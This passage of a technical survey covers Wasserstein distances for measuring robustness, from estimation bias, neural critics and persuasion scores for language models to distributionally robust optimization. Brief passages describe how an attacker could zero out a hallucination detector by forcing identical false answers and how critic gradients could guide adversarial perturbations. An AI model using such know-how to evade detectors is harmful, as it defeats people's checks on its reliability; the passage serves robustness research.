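$$S_\eta(\mu,\nu) = W_{1,\eta}(\mu,\nu) - \tfrac12 W_{1,\eta}(\mu,\mu) - \tfrac12 W_{1,\eta}(\nu,\nu).$$

As $\eta$ shrinks to zero, the Sinkhorn divergence $S_\eta$ approaches W1. As $\eta$ grows, it approaches half of a squared maximum mean discrepancy with kernel $-d$, which can rank attacks differently from W1. In the severity example, W1 from the clean distribution P is 0.2 for A and 1.6 for both B and C. The large-$\eta$ limit is 0.04 for A, 0.32 for B and 1.6 for C, so B no longer ties with C. Reports of a Sinkhorn divergence should therefore include $\eta$.

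Sliced distances project every answer onto a random direction, compute W1 along that line by sorting, and average over many directions. Projection never lengthens a move, so the sliced distance is at most W1, and a large sliced distance proves that W1 is large. However, W1 can still be large when the sliced distance is small. For example, if an attack moves every answer by the same vector of length 1, W1 is 1, but the sliced distance is 0.26 in 10 dimensions and 0.08 in 100.

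A third option is to add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate of both distributions. By the triangle inequality, this lowers W1 by at most $2\sigma\sqrt{k}$ in $k$ dimensions, which is 0.63 for $\sigma = 0.1$ and $k = 10$.

### Why high dimensions need so many samples

The expected W1 between a distribution and a sample of $n$ points from it shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ in one dimension. In $k \ge 3$ dimensions, the rate is generally $n^{-1/k}$. Halving the error then takes $2^k$ times as many samples, or 1,024 times as many in 10 dimensions. With a solver that takes $n^3$ steps, this multiplies the computation by about a billion.

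The cause is the empty space between sample points. Suppose the true distribution is uniform on a cube with sides of length 1 in 10 dimensions, and $n = 1{,}000$ points are placed anywhere in it. Balls of radius 0.43 around the points have a total volume of about one half, so at least about half of the cube lies outside all of them. The mass there must travel at least 0.43 to reach any point, so W1 is at least about 0.21 however the points are arranged. Kuhn and colleagues cite a general theorem that no distribution on $n$ points can converge faster than the $n^{-1/k}$ rate, which random samples achieve.

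How fast the estimation error shrinks depends on the dimension of the region where the answers lie, which may be much smaller than the number of coordinates. Stanczuk and colleagues cite estimates of around 20 dimensions for common image collections with thousands of pixel values per picture. If a model's answers come from a fixed, finite set of labels or scores, the error shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, whatever the dimension.

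Galichon and Henry explain that sliced and smoothed distances also have an $n^{-1/2}$ rate in any dimension because they measure something less detailed than W1. The same is true of the Sinkhorn divergence when $\eta$ is large. Stanczuk and colleagues drew pairs of samples from one 20-dimensional Gaussian, so the true distance was zero. With $\eta = 100$, the divergence was close to zero at 500 points, while W1 was still far from zero at 10,000. They estimated by extrapolation that reducing W1 to 0.1 would take over $10^{20}$ points.

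### Two samples from the same distribution

Suppose a model's clean distribution is A, which assigns probability 0.8 to the answer 2 and 0.2 to the answer 3. If two independent samples are both drawn from A, the true distance between their underlying distributions is zero. But the samples usually contain different numbers of 3s, so W1 between them averages 0.14 with ten answers in each sample and 0.014 with 1,000.

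Duality shows that the bias is always upward. The estimate is the largest difference in sample averages over all 1-Lipschitz test functions $f$, and the maximizing function can exploit accidents of the sample. Writing $\hat{\mathbb{E}}$ for a sample average,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_f\big(\hat{\mathbb{E}}_\nu[f]-\hat{\mathbb{E}}_\mu[f]\big)\Big] \;\ge\; \sup_f\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{\mathbb{E}}_\nu[f]-\hat{\mathbb{E}}_\mu[f]\big] \;=\; W_1(\mu,\nu).$$

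Kuhn and colleagues describe the reverse of this effect, the "optimizer's curse", in which the decision with the lowest loss on a sample tends to have a higher loss than expected.

Repeating the measurement does not reveal the bias. The estimates cluster around their own average, so ten runs could agree closely and all be much too high. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, quote a bound on the probability that W1 between a sample and its distribution exceeds its mean by a given amount. For 1,000 points in the 10-dimensional cube, that probability is at most 0.0003 for an excess of 0.2.

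Testers therefore need a clean-versus-clean baseline, which is the estimate for two separate samples of answers to the same clean input. But subtracting this baseline does not reliably correct the estimate. If an attack adds 5 to every score from A, every perturbed answer is above every clean one, so the estimate equals the difference between the sample averages. Its mean is exactly 5, the true W1, and subtracting the ten-answer baseline would lower it to 4.86.

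A permutation test checks only whether the two distributions differ. It pools the clean and perturbed answers, splits them at random many times into two groups of the original sizes, and recomputes W1 for each split. The p-value is the fraction of these splits with a W1 at least as large as the original. If the input change had no effect, every split was equally likely, so a small p-value is evidence of a shift. Rauba and colleagues built a test for language models on this principle.

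### The perturbations nobody tried

As with adversarial risk, an incomplete search can only understate the worst case, even if every W1 value is exact. In the severity example, a tester who tries only edit A will find a shift of 0.2 and miss the two edits that cause shifts of 1.6. Sampling a million answers would make the estimate of 0.2 more precise, but finding the larger shifts requires a better search.

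Testing more edits can also make the sampling error worse. Suppose a model has clean distribution A and no edit changes it. A tester tries 100 edits, comparing ten new clean answers with ten perturbed ones for each. The largest of the 100 estimates is at least 0.5 about two-thirds of the time. Sampling new answers for the edit with the largest estimate removes this selection effect and brings the average estimate back to 0.14, the usual bias for samples of ten.

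One error raises the reported maximum and the other lowers it, so the maximum is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the worst shift. A report should give the baseline and sample size separately from the search method and number of perturbations tried.

### Neural critics

Duality also lets us estimate W1 by searching for a witness function. A neural network called a critic assigns a number to each answer, and we train it to widen the gap between its averages on the two samples. Training uses small batches, so we don't have to compute the full table of distances.

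The difficulty is keeping the critic 1-Lipschitz. The usual method, which Gulrajani and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a gradient penalty. If $y_i$ are the clean answers and $y'_i$ the perturbed ones, training maximizes

$$\frac1n\sum_i f(y'_i) - \frac1n\sum_i f(y_i) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[(\|\nabla f(r)\|-1)^2\big],$$

where $r$ is a random point on a line between a clean answer and a perturbed one. The target slope is 1 because a witness changes by the full distance along every move in the best plan. But the best plan is unknown, so the penalty uses lines between randomly paired answers. It also only discourages other slopes, so the critic may be steeper than 1 in places and overstate W1.

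The method is still common. *Recovering Counterfactual Distributions via Wasserstein GANs* (2026) uses it, assuming that the critic approximates the Wasserstein distance. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that limiting a critic's slope does not guarantee that training has found the true witness.

Stanczuk and colleagues tested the assumption on two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They first solved the transport problem exactly, which gave a W1 of 41.21. They then trained a critic on the same two sets for 300,000 updates, using batches of 64 images, and divided its estimate by the steepest slope they observed. The result was about a tenth of the exact value. Changing the penalty weight, batch size, learning rate and network design did not correct this underestimate. The critic's task was also easier than when training an image generator, where the critic typically gets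 at most ten updates before the generator changes.

This shows that the critic failed to find W1 between the two sets of pictures, but it is weaker evidence about the distance between the underlying distributions. Both sets came from CIFAR-10, so if the selection was random, the true distance was zero and the 41.21 was itself sampling error. A second experiment mostly avoids this problem by using a mixture of eight Gaussians in two dimensions, where 1,000 samples give a fairly accurate W1. At the end of training, W1 was still 6.92 times the critic's estimate.

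### Average faces that beat real ones

An accurate W1 between small batches can also mislead. Stanczuk and colleagues measured distances from batches of real faces in the CelebA collection. Cluster centres had a mean W1 of 39.44 from these batches, and copies of the average face had 47.91. Both were closer than other batches of real faces were. Cluster centres score well because, as the paper proves, the centres that minimize the average distance to the data also minimize W1 among all distributions on a given number of points.

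Stanczuk and colleagues largely blame the pixel-by-pixel ground metric, which they showed can put a slightly altered photograph further from the original than an unrelated picture. They also trained generators on Sinkhorn divergences, with $\eta$ from 0.01 to 100, and still got blurry faces. But sampling error can reverse the ranking even when the data aren't images. For Gaussians in more than 15 dimensions, they found that copies of the mean were closer to a sample than a second sample was.

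Comparing the estimate with a baseline W1 between two clean samples can miss attacks that make a model's answers less varied. Suppose the clean answers follow a standard Gaussian in 20 dimensions, and an attack makes the model always return the mean. The true W1 is about 4.4, but with small samples the estimate can fall below the baseline. A permutation test would still detect the attack because a random split puts copies of the mean in both groups. These copies pair up at zero distance, so W1 after a split is typically about 3.1 or less.

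### Exactly Lipschitz critics

Anil and colleagues avoid the penalty with critics that are 1-Lipschitz by design, using length-preserving weight matrices. ReLU activations would be too restrictive in these critics, because a ReLU network of this kind with slope 1 almost everywhere must be linear and so cannot represent $|y|$. They replace ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts the numbers within each group. Sorting only rearranges the numbers, so it doesn't shrink any gradient.

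They tested these critics on pairs of distributions with a W1 of exactly 1. In 512 dimensions, a seven-layer ReLU critic estimated 0.49, while a critic that sorted pairs of numbers estimated 0.88 and one that sorted the whole layer estimated 1.00. For a CIFAR-10 image generator, where the exact value was unknown, the estimate rose from 1.39 with ReLU to 2.23 with GroupSort. The higher estimate is better because a 1-Lipschitz critic cannot give an estimate above W1.

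However, the bound applies to W1 between the training samples, which is biased upward. Freezing the trained critic and averaging its outputs on new answers avoids this bias. The difference between the two averages is then at most the true W1 in expectation, and its random error does not depend on the dimension. If answers are never more than 10 apart, and there are 10,000 new answers from each distribution, subtracting 0.17 from the difference gives a lower bound on W1 with 95% confidence. Because the perturbation is within the budget, this is also a lower bound on the worst shift, however incomplete the search was. A low value does not prove robustness, since the critic or the search may have been weak.

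Later tests have found no neural method that reliably estimates the exact W1. Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev (2022), in *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?*, built test cases by choosing a 1-Lipschitz function and moving each point along a line where the function falls at slope 1. Complementary slackness makes this transport plan optimal, so the average distance moved is the exact W1. In up to 128 dimensions, they tested eleven methods, including gradient penalties and the networks of Anil and colleagues, and judged none precise. Solving the transport problem exactly on batches worked well in low dimensions but greatly overestimated W1 in high ones. In their 2026 survey, Galichon and Henry still call the gradient penalty the preferred method, but describe the enforcement of the Lipschitz constraint as unsatisfactory.

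Critics may be more useful for finding attacks than for measuring them. The gradient of a witness gives the direction in which moving an answer changes W1 fastest. On face images, Korotin and colleagues found that gradient-penalty critics recovered this direction well, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. If a model's outputs vary smoothly with its input, an adversary could use this direction to choose a perturbation, then measure the resulting shift on new samples with another method.

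## Measuring shifts in language model answers

Subtraction gives the distance between two severity scores, but text has no default distance. The spelling of "lovely", "great" and "meh" doesn't show which two are close in meaning, so someone has to choose a ground cost.

### Three ground costs for text

The simplest distance between answers is 1 for any two that differ, which makes W1 equal to total variation. This suits questions with one right answer, such as what a country's capital is, but not requests for advice, which a model can word in many ways.

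If the answers are numbers, the ground cost can be the absolute difference between them. For ratings from 0 to 9, dividing this difference by 9 makes the maximum ground cost 1.

For other text, a common choice is the cosine distance between embeddings. An embedding is a vector that a neural network assigns to a text, ideally so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. If the angle between two embeddings is $\theta$, their cosine distance is $1 - \cos\theta$. The quality of this measure depends on the embedding, which may barely change even when the text's meaning is reversed, for example by an added "not".

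The first two costs are metrics, so Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality applies to them. Cosine distance is not, because it violates the triangle inequality, as Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, explains. He lists two alternatives that satisfy it. One is the angle itself, and the other is the chord $\sqrt{2 - 2\cos\theta}$, which is the straight-line distance between the two embeddings after scaling both to length 1. Suppose three answers have embeddings that point at 0°, 45° and 90°:

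| Ground cost | 0° to 45° | 0° to 90° through 45° | 0° to 90° directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1 |
| Chord | 0.77 | 1.53 | 1.41 |
| Angle | 45° | 90° | 90° |

Duality with a single test function fails for cosine distance, as it does for squared distance, because the detour through the second answer is shorter than the direct route. If a test function changes by at most the cosine distance between each pair of these answers, it changes by at most 0.59 between the first and the third. But moving all the probability from the first to the third means moving it a cosine distance of 1.

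The cosine distance between two unit vectors is half the squared length of the chord between them, so a transport cost built on it behaves like a squared $W_2$. If this cost is $C$, then $W_1$ with chord length as the ground metric is at most $\sqrt{2C}$. For example, a cosine cost of 0.02 allows a $W_1$ of up to 0.2, which is ten times as large.

The chord and the angle have a milder defect. Two different texts can have embeddings that point in the same direction, so a distance of zero doesn't prove that the wording stayed the same. Duality still holds, but only for test functions that give any two such texts the same value.

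### Distance to a target answer

A language model asked for the official language of Austria should answer German. If the user first writes that a new census found Tagalog to be the most common language there, the model may shift some probability to Tagalog even though German remains the most likely answer. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du et al., 2025) proposes a way to measure this shift.

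Let $q$ be the question, $c$ the added text (the context), and $\sigma$ a target distribution that the tester chooses. With $W$ as the transport cost for the chosen ground cost $d$, the targeted persuasion score (TPS) is

$$\mathrm{TPS} = W\big(m(q), \sigma\big) - W\big(m(cq), \sigma\big).$$

The score is the distance to the target without the context, minus the distance with it. It is positive if the context moved the answers towards the target and negative if it moved them away.

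Usually the target is a single answer $a^*$. There is then only one transport plan, so the score is the drop in the average distance to $a^*$:

$$\mathrm{TPS} = \mathbb{E}_{A\sim m(q)}\big[d(A,a^*)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{A\sim m(cq)}\big[d(A,a^*)\big].$$

If all different answers are equally far apart, the score is the increase in the probability of $a^*$, which Nguyen and colleagues call BasicTPS. If the answers are ratings and the target is 9, the score is the rise in the average rating, divided by 9. So in the most common cases, the score can be computed without an optimal transport solver.

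The sign of BasicTPS indicates whether the answers moved towards the target or away from it, which a plain distance does not. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a model that starts with probability 0.25 on each of four options, A to D, and a context meant to push it towards A. BasicTPS is 0.75 if the model ends up always answering A, and −0.25 if it ends up always answering B. An earlier score based on KL divergence is the same in both cases. So is W1 between the answers before and after, which is 0.75 if there is a distance of 1 between every two options. The sign comes from the target, and any distance could be used with a target in the same way.

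In exchange, the score misses movement that leaves the distance to the target unchanged. If the target rating is 5 and a context moves a model from always answering 3 to always answering 7, the TPS is zero, although W1 is 4/9. The triangle inequality gives a one-sided link between the two:

$$|\mathrm{TPS}| \le W_1\big(m(q), m(cq)\big).$$

A large score therefore proves that the answers moved a long way, but only if the ground cost is a metric. In the example with three embeddings, suppose the target is the answer at 90° and a context moves the model from always giving the answer at 0° to always giving the one at 45°. With cosine distance, the score is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71, more than twice the transport cost of 0.29.

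The numerical cost in the paper also has a problem, because it is zero whenever an answer is not on the scale. Suppose a model always rates a film 0, and a context makes it refuse to give a rating. Its distance to a target of 9 falls from 1 to 0, so the score is 1, the maximum, although the model never gave a higher rating. Setting the distance between a refusal and any rating to 1 would fix this and make the cost a metric.

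### What the persuasion tests found

The first test used 500 questions about official languages. Nguyen and colleagues put a false statement before each question, for example that the official language of Brazil is French, and gave both to Qwen-2.5 7B Instruct, a small open-weight model. Scores were generally higher when the model's top answer switched to the false one, which is almost guaranteed because BasicTPS is the rise in the false answer's probability. In the more interesting cases, the statement moved enough probability to produce a high score without changing the top answer.

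The second test covered 100 words with four dictionary senses each. GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences for each of the 400 senses. For instance, a sentence about a run to the pharmacy should push a model towards "a short trip or errand" as the meaning of "run". The average score towards a sense the sentences did not use was always significantly below zero. The score towards the intended sense was significantly above zero for all but 31 of the 400 senses (7.75%).

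At least some of the 31 may reflect a ceiling, because BasicTPS can't exceed one minus the target's starting probability. For "charm", the sense "attract" scored −0.001, while the other three senses scored between 0.978 and 0.993. Those three can't have started with more than about 5% of the probability between them, so "attract" probably started with nearly all of it and had little room to gain more.

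Nguyen and colleagues also scored the senses with cosine distance as the ground cost. The gap between BasicTPS and this cosine score had a rank correlation of −0.96 with the cosine distance between senses, so the cosine score discounted a move more heavily when the two senses were close. The definitions imply a correlation near −1, because if a context moves all the probability from one sense to another at distance $d$, BasicTPS is 1 and the cosine score is $d$, which leaves a gap of $1 - d$. The correlation confirms that the score works as designed, but it doesn't show that the embedding's distances match a person's.

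In the third group of tests, the model rated films from 0 to 9 after reading reviews written by ChatGPT. With only a few reviews, negative ones moved the rating more than positive ones did, but the difference faded as the number of reviews grew. Small Llama and Gemma models showed the same pattern.

To test whether position matters, Nguyen and colleagues took nine positive reviews and one negative review and moved the negative one through all ten positions. They flagged a position if its score was more than three median absolute deviations from the median of the ten. In all four sizes of Qwen-2.5 they tested, the negative review had the most influence when it came first or last. The most likely rating did not reveal this pattern, because it can stay the same while the average rating falls. A Llama model also showed the effect, but Gemma 7B did not.

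In a more practical test, Qwen-2.5 7B rated sentences from British party manifestos on a scale from 1 (extremely left) to 5 (extremely right). The target was the rounded average of expert ratings. Adding detailed definitions of left and right hardly changed the answers on average, with mean scores of 0.011 for social policy and 0.016 for economic policy. Adding five expert-rated examples gave mean scores of 0.062 for social policy and −0.072 for economic policy, so the economic policy examples moved the model's answers away from the experts' ratings. An unsigned distance would have been positive in both cases, and a tester could easily have concluded that both sets of examples helped.

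These scores come directly from the model's probabilities, which avoids the upward bias of W1 estimates from samples. But Nguyen and colleagues used only next-token probabilities, so their method can't distinguish two answers that begin with the same token. The method also needs a finite list of possible answers, so for open-ended text they suggest grouping replies by meaning first.

### Which words in a prompt matter

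The targeted score treats the added text as a single block. Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, break a prompt into words and estimate how much each one affects the answer. Their method, gSMILE, makes many edited copies of a prompt by removing or replacing words. For the $j$-th copy it records three things:

- a list $z_j$ of ones and zeros, which shows the words that the edit kept;
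- the distance $\delta_j$ between the original and edited prompts;
- the distance $\Delta_j$ between the model's answers to them.

It then fits a linear model by choosing $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ to minimize

$$\sum_j w_j\big(\theta_0 + \theta^\top z_j - \Delta_j\big)^2, \qquad w_j = e^{-(\delta_j/\sigma)^2},$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls. A copy at distance $\sigma$ from the original has weight 0.37, and one at $2\sigma$ has weight 0.02, so the fit depends mainly on small edits. The size of each entry of $\theta$ estimates how much the answer depends on that word, and gSMILE displays the result as a heatmap over the prompt.

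Dehghani and colleagues define $\Delta_j$ as the Wasserstein distance between two output distributions, but they compute the Word Mover's Distance between generated texts. This is also a $W_1$ distance, but it compares each text's distribution over its own words, using the Euclidean distance between word embeddings as the ground metric. It ignores word order. If each prompt gets only one answer, $\Delta_j$ also mixes the effect of the edit with chance variation between answers. The method uses a resampling test to discard edits with no significant effect.

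The linear model also has a weaker foundation than the paper suggests. Dehghani and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz function is differentiable and therefore nearly linear close to the original prompt. But a Lipschitz function can have a corner, as $|t|$ does at zero, and the distance from the original output distribution can have one at the original prompt. The linear fit therefore has to be checked case by case. For "What is the meaning of life?", with 32 edited prompts, the model explained about 70% of the weighted variation for each of GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 2.1.

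Across ten prompts, the heatmaps ranked words the researchers had marked as important above other words 84% to 88% of the time. But the heatmaps could change considerably after a trivial edit. When the researchers added one irrelevant token to each prompt, the sets of important words before and after had an average overlap (shared words divided by all words in either set) of 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Llama and 0.44 for Claude.

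### Comparing similarities instead of answers

Rauba and colleagues make the same kind of comparison without measuring distances in the full embedding space. They argue that estimating a whole distribution there would take far too many samples, because embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. They add that embeddings also record a lot about what each answer says, which is unnecessary for measuring only how much the answers shifted.

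Their method samples $k$ answers to the original prompt and $k$ to the changed one. It computes the cosine similarity of every pair of original answers, giving $k(k-1)/2$ numbers, and of every original answer with every changed one, giving $k^2$ numbers. If the change had no effect, the two collections should look alike. The method uses Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how much they differ and a permutation test to get a p-value. The test shuffles the answers instead of the similarities, because similarities that share an answer are not independent. The method uses cosine similarity only to summarize pairs, so the failure of the triangle inequality does not matter here.

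In one case study, Rauba and colleagues put a role, such as "Act as a doctor", before a healthcare question. A medical role should hardly change the answers, but a role such as comedian should change them. For GPT-4, the divergences for four medical roles were between 0.20 and 0.25, and none was statistically significant. Of the four other roles, the comedian (0.32) and a reviewer for a machine learning conference (0.28) had significant effects, but a child (0.27) and a robot from the future (0.15) did not. For the smaller Gemma-2-9B, three medical roles had significant effects and none of the other roles did. They conclude that smaller models are less robust.

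That conclusion depends on the choice of statistic and embedding model. In a rerun with a Wasserstein distance instead of Jensen-Shannon divergence, the comedian, reviewer and child roles had significant effects and the other five did not, much as expected. But with energy distance, a relative of maximum mean discrepancy, all eight roles had significant effects. All four medical roles also had significant effects when the researchers replaced their usual embedding model with any of three others. A result of "no significant shift" therefore means only that the test could not detect a shift with that embedding, statistic and number of samples.

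The design can also miss a change entirely. Suppose a model recommends surgery half the time and radiation half the time, and an edit makes it always recommend surgery. Two original answers agree half the time, and so do an original answer and a changed one. The two sets of similarities therefore have the same distribution, so the true Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero and sampling more answers doesn't help. W1 between the original and changed answers is 0.5 if the two treatments are at distance 1. Maximum mean discrepancy would also detect the change, because its formula includes the similarity of the changed answers to each other, which now always agree.

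### Stability of a hallucination detector

Distances between answers to a single prompt can also help detect hallucinations, or invented answers. Repeated answers should be similar if the model has learned the answer, whereas invented answers tend to vary. In *Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models*, Ding, Hu and Fan (2026) sample ten answers and represent each by the vectors that a middle layer of the model computes for its tokens. They then average $W_2$ over all pairs of answers to get a score called AvgWD, and a high score suggests a hallucination.

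For each of five open-weight models, a hallucinated case scored higher than a correct one 70% to 74% of the time, averaged over question answering, mathematics and summarization tasks. The best of five existing methods was one or two percentage points lower on each model.

The paper also proves that small changes to the token vectors have a limited effect on the score. Let $z_{i,1}, \dots, z_{i,m_i}$ be the vectors for the $i$-th answer, and let $z'_{i,t}$ be the changed vectors. Suppose that for every answer

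$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{t=1}^{m_i}\|z_{i,t} - z'_{i,t}\|^2} \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

Then AvgWD changes by at most $2\varepsilon$. Pairing each token with its changed version gives a valid transport plan, so each answer moves by at most $\varepsilon$ in $W_2$. By the triangle inequality, the distance between two answers changes by at most $2\varepsilon$, and so does the average over all pairs. If the detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds some threshold, a score more than $2\varepsilon$ above that threshold will still raise the alarm after any such change.

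The theorem assumes that every answer keeps the same number of tokens and that the vectors move only a little. An edit to the prompt can make the model write different answers, and the theorem does not bound $\varepsilon$ in that case. The theorem shows that the score is robust to small noise in the model's internal vectors, a weaker property than robustness to adversarial prompts. Ding and colleagues did not test the score against an attack. An attacker who made the model repeat one false answer word for word would reduce the score to zero.

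### Ordinary edits and deliberate attacks

None of these Wasserstein-based studies searched for the most damaging input. Nguyen and colleagues came closest to an attack when they used false statements about official languages to change the answer, but they did not optimize the wording. Their film reviews and definitions are ordinary context, as are the roles that Rauba and colleagues assigned. The word edits in gSMILE are meant to explain an answer.

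The same is true of *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to summarize text consistently despite typing errors, deletions, synonyms and paraphrases in the prompt. Because a summary can stay similar overall while one crucial fact changes, the method splits the output into segments, matches the clean and perturbed segments by optimal transport, and penalizes the segments whose meaning drifts most. It compares the model's internal vectors as the model processes the same reference summary after the clean prompt and again after the perturbed one, so the penalty does not measure the shift between freely written answers.

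*SALMAN* (2025) used attack software, including TextAttack, a toolkit for generating adversarial text, but it measured the effects with cosine similarity and KL divergence instead of a transport distance. For its simpler edits, it controlled the size of the change by Levenshtein distance, the fewest characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. This gives text a rough counterpart to the pixel budget for images, although changing a single character can reverse a sentence's meaning, as when "now" becomes "not".

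A tester could combine these methods by searching all prompts within a fixed Levenshtein distance for the one with the highest targeted persuasion score. If the ground cost is a metric, the highest score found is a lower bound on the largest W1 shift that prompts within that edit distance can cause. Cosine distance is not a metric, so the bound can fail because the score can exceed the transport cost between the original and attacked answers.

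## Worst-case loss when the data distribution moves

Wasserstein distances can also limit how far an adversary moves the data distribution. The adversary may replace the data distribution $Q$ with any distribution $Q'$ in the Wasserstein ball defined by $W_1(Q', Q) \le \rho$, where $\rho$ is the adversary's budget.

Each data point $z = (x, y)$ is an input with its true label. The usual ground metric is the distance between inputs if the labels agree and infinity if they differ, so the adversary may alter a picture but not relabel it. Let $\ell(z)$ be the model's loss on $z$. The worst-case loss is

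$$\sup_{W_1(Q',Q)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_{z'\sim Q'}[\ell(z')].$$

Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization chooses the model that minimizes the worst-case loss. Kuhn and colleagues motivate it without an adversary, by noting that $Q$ is in practice only a training sample and the true distribution lies some distance away. If the ball is wide enough to contain the true distribution, the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the true loss.

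### Ordinary loss plus L times the radius

By Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality, the average of a loss with Lipschitz constant $L$ changes by at most $L$ times W1. This holds for data distributions just as it does for output distributions, so

$$\sup_{W_1(Q',Q)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_{Q'}[\ell] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] + L\rho.$$

The same $L$ applies to every distribution in the ball. The drawback is that $L$ is the steepest slope of the loss anywhere, including places where the increase in loss would not justify moving any data point there.

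### Putting a price on movement

The exact worst case comes from a dual problem. Suppose the adversary may move each point as far as it likes but pays a price $\lambda$ per unit of distance. The best attack on a point $z$ then earns

$$\varphi_\lambda(z) = \sup_{z'}\big[\ell(z') - \lambda\, d(z', z)\big],$$

and the worst-case loss is

$$\sup_{W_1(Q',Q)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_{Q'}[\ell] \;=\; \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\rho + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\varphi_\lambda(z)\big]\Big\}.$$

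The second term is the average loss after the attacks, minus what the adversary paid for them. The first term adds back the most that an adversary inside the ball could have paid. For any coupling of $Q$ and $Q'$ with average distance at most $\rho$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(Z')] \;\le\; \lambda\rho + \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Z') - \lambda\, d(Z',Z)\big] \;\le\; \lambda\rho + \mathbb{E}_Q[\varphi_\lambda(Z)],$$

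so every price gives a valid upper bound. At $\lambda = L$ no move earns more than it costs, so $\varphi_L = \ell$ and the expression becomes the Lipschitz bound. Proving that the best price closes the gap completely is harder, but it holds under quite general conditions, according to Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization*. A search over all distributions in the ball has become a search over one number, with a separate attack on each data point.

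For example, suppose half the inputs are at 0 and half at 2. The loss is zero up to 3, rises in a straight line to 1 at 4, and stays at 1 from there on. Its Lipschitz constant is 1 and its ordinary average is 0. The only attack worth paying for moves a point all the way to 4. At a price of $\lambda$ this earns $1 - 2\lambda$ from a point at 2 and $1 - 4\lambda$ from a point at 0, if those numbers are positive. The dual problem is to minimize

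$$\lambda\rho + \tfrac12\max(0,\, 1-2\lambda) + \tfrac12\max(0,\, 1-4\lambda).$$

| Radius $\rho$ | Best price $\lambda$ | Worst-case loss | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1/4 | 0.625 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

With a radius of 0.5, the adversary can move half of the points at 2, which are a quarter of the data. With a radius of 1.5, it can move all of the points at 2 and a quarter of the points at 0. The optimal Lagrange multiplier is the rate at which the worst-case loss increases with the radius. It falls from 1/2 to 1/4 once all the points at 2 have been moved, and to zero once every point has a loss of 1.

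### Sinha and colleagues' fixed price

For a deep network, even one of these attacks can be hard to compute. Finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard when the network uses ReLU activations, as Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, prove. They made the problem manageable by giving up control of the radius. Their method fixes a high price $\lambda$ and charges for squared distance, so the adversary maximizes

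$$\ell(x', y) - \lambda\|x' - x\|^2.$$

If the gradient of the loss has Lipschitz constant $\beta$, the loss can curve upwards by at most $\beta$, while subtracting the squared-distance penalty adds downward curvature of $2\lambda$. Once $2\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$, the penalised loss has a single peak, and gradient ascent finds it. This method does not work for W1 because the unsquared distance lacks this curvature. The method also requires a smooth loss, so Sinha and colleagues replaced ReLU with a smooth activation.

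Training moves each example by 15 steps of gradient ascent, then updates the weights to lower the loss at the new position. This takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. The radius is computed at the end as $\hat\rho$, the average squared distance that the training points moved.

The same calculation yields a certificate. With high probability over the $n$ training points, every $\rho$ satisfies

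$$\text{worst-case loss on the true distribution} \;\le\; \lambda\rho + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \varphi_\lambda(z_i) + \text{an error of order } \frac{1}{\sqrt n}.$$

At $\rho = \hat\rho$, the first two terms add up to the average loss on the moved training points. Those points form a distribution inside the ball around the sample, so no smaller number is an upper bound on the worst-case expected loss over that ball.

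In tests on the MNIST handwritten digits, Sinha and colleagues' method and four alternatives all labelled at least 99% of clean digits correctly. Their model resisted small attacks best but did worse than some of the alternatives against large ones. Its guarantee requires a large penalty on moving the data, which means a small radius. Even with the penalty they used, the penalized loss was guaranteed to have a single peak for only 98% of the training digits. On the rest, gradient ascent may stop at a lower peak and make the computed certificate too small. They also warned that the error term may be too large for security-critical uses, and left it out of their plots.

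The method is now mainly of historical interest for image classifiers. The standard defence became training with the objective of Mądry and colleagues, which sets a fixed limit on how far each input can be perturbed. RobustBench tests models under the same kind of limit. Later work on Wasserstein balls has focused on sharper bounds for trained networks and on measuring their stability.

### When Lipschitz regularization is exact

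Lipschitz regularization trains a model to minimize its average loss plus $\rho L$. It is the same as minimizing the worst-case loss whenever the Lipschitz bound is exact.

The worst-case increase in average loss equals $L\rho$ if the loss is convex and the inputs are unbounded. The adversary takes a tiny share $s$ of the probability at one data point and moves it a distance $\rho/s$, which uses up the whole radius. The slope of a convex loss never decreases as the point moves in a straight line, so over a long enough distance the loss rises by almost $L$ per unit in the steepest direction. As $s$ shrinks, the average loss rises by nearly $L\rho$. Gao and colleagues point out that earlier proofs of this equality relied on both conditions. Much real data is bounded, as pixel values are, and most losses in deep learning are not convex.

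Le and colleagues give a simple case where the bound is too large at every radius. All the data sit at $x = 2$, and the loss is

$$\ell(x) = \begin{cases} |x| & \text{if } |x| \le 1,\\ \tfrac12|x| + \tfrac12 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The Lipschitz constant is 1 because of the steep part between −1 and 1. But the loss there is lower than at 2, where the data are, so an adversary can only increase the loss by moving the data outwards. The slope in that direction is 1/2, so the worst-case loss is exactly $1.5 + \rho/2$. If the data were at 0 instead, the adversary could move them along the steep part, and the Lipschitz bound would be exact for every radius up to 1.

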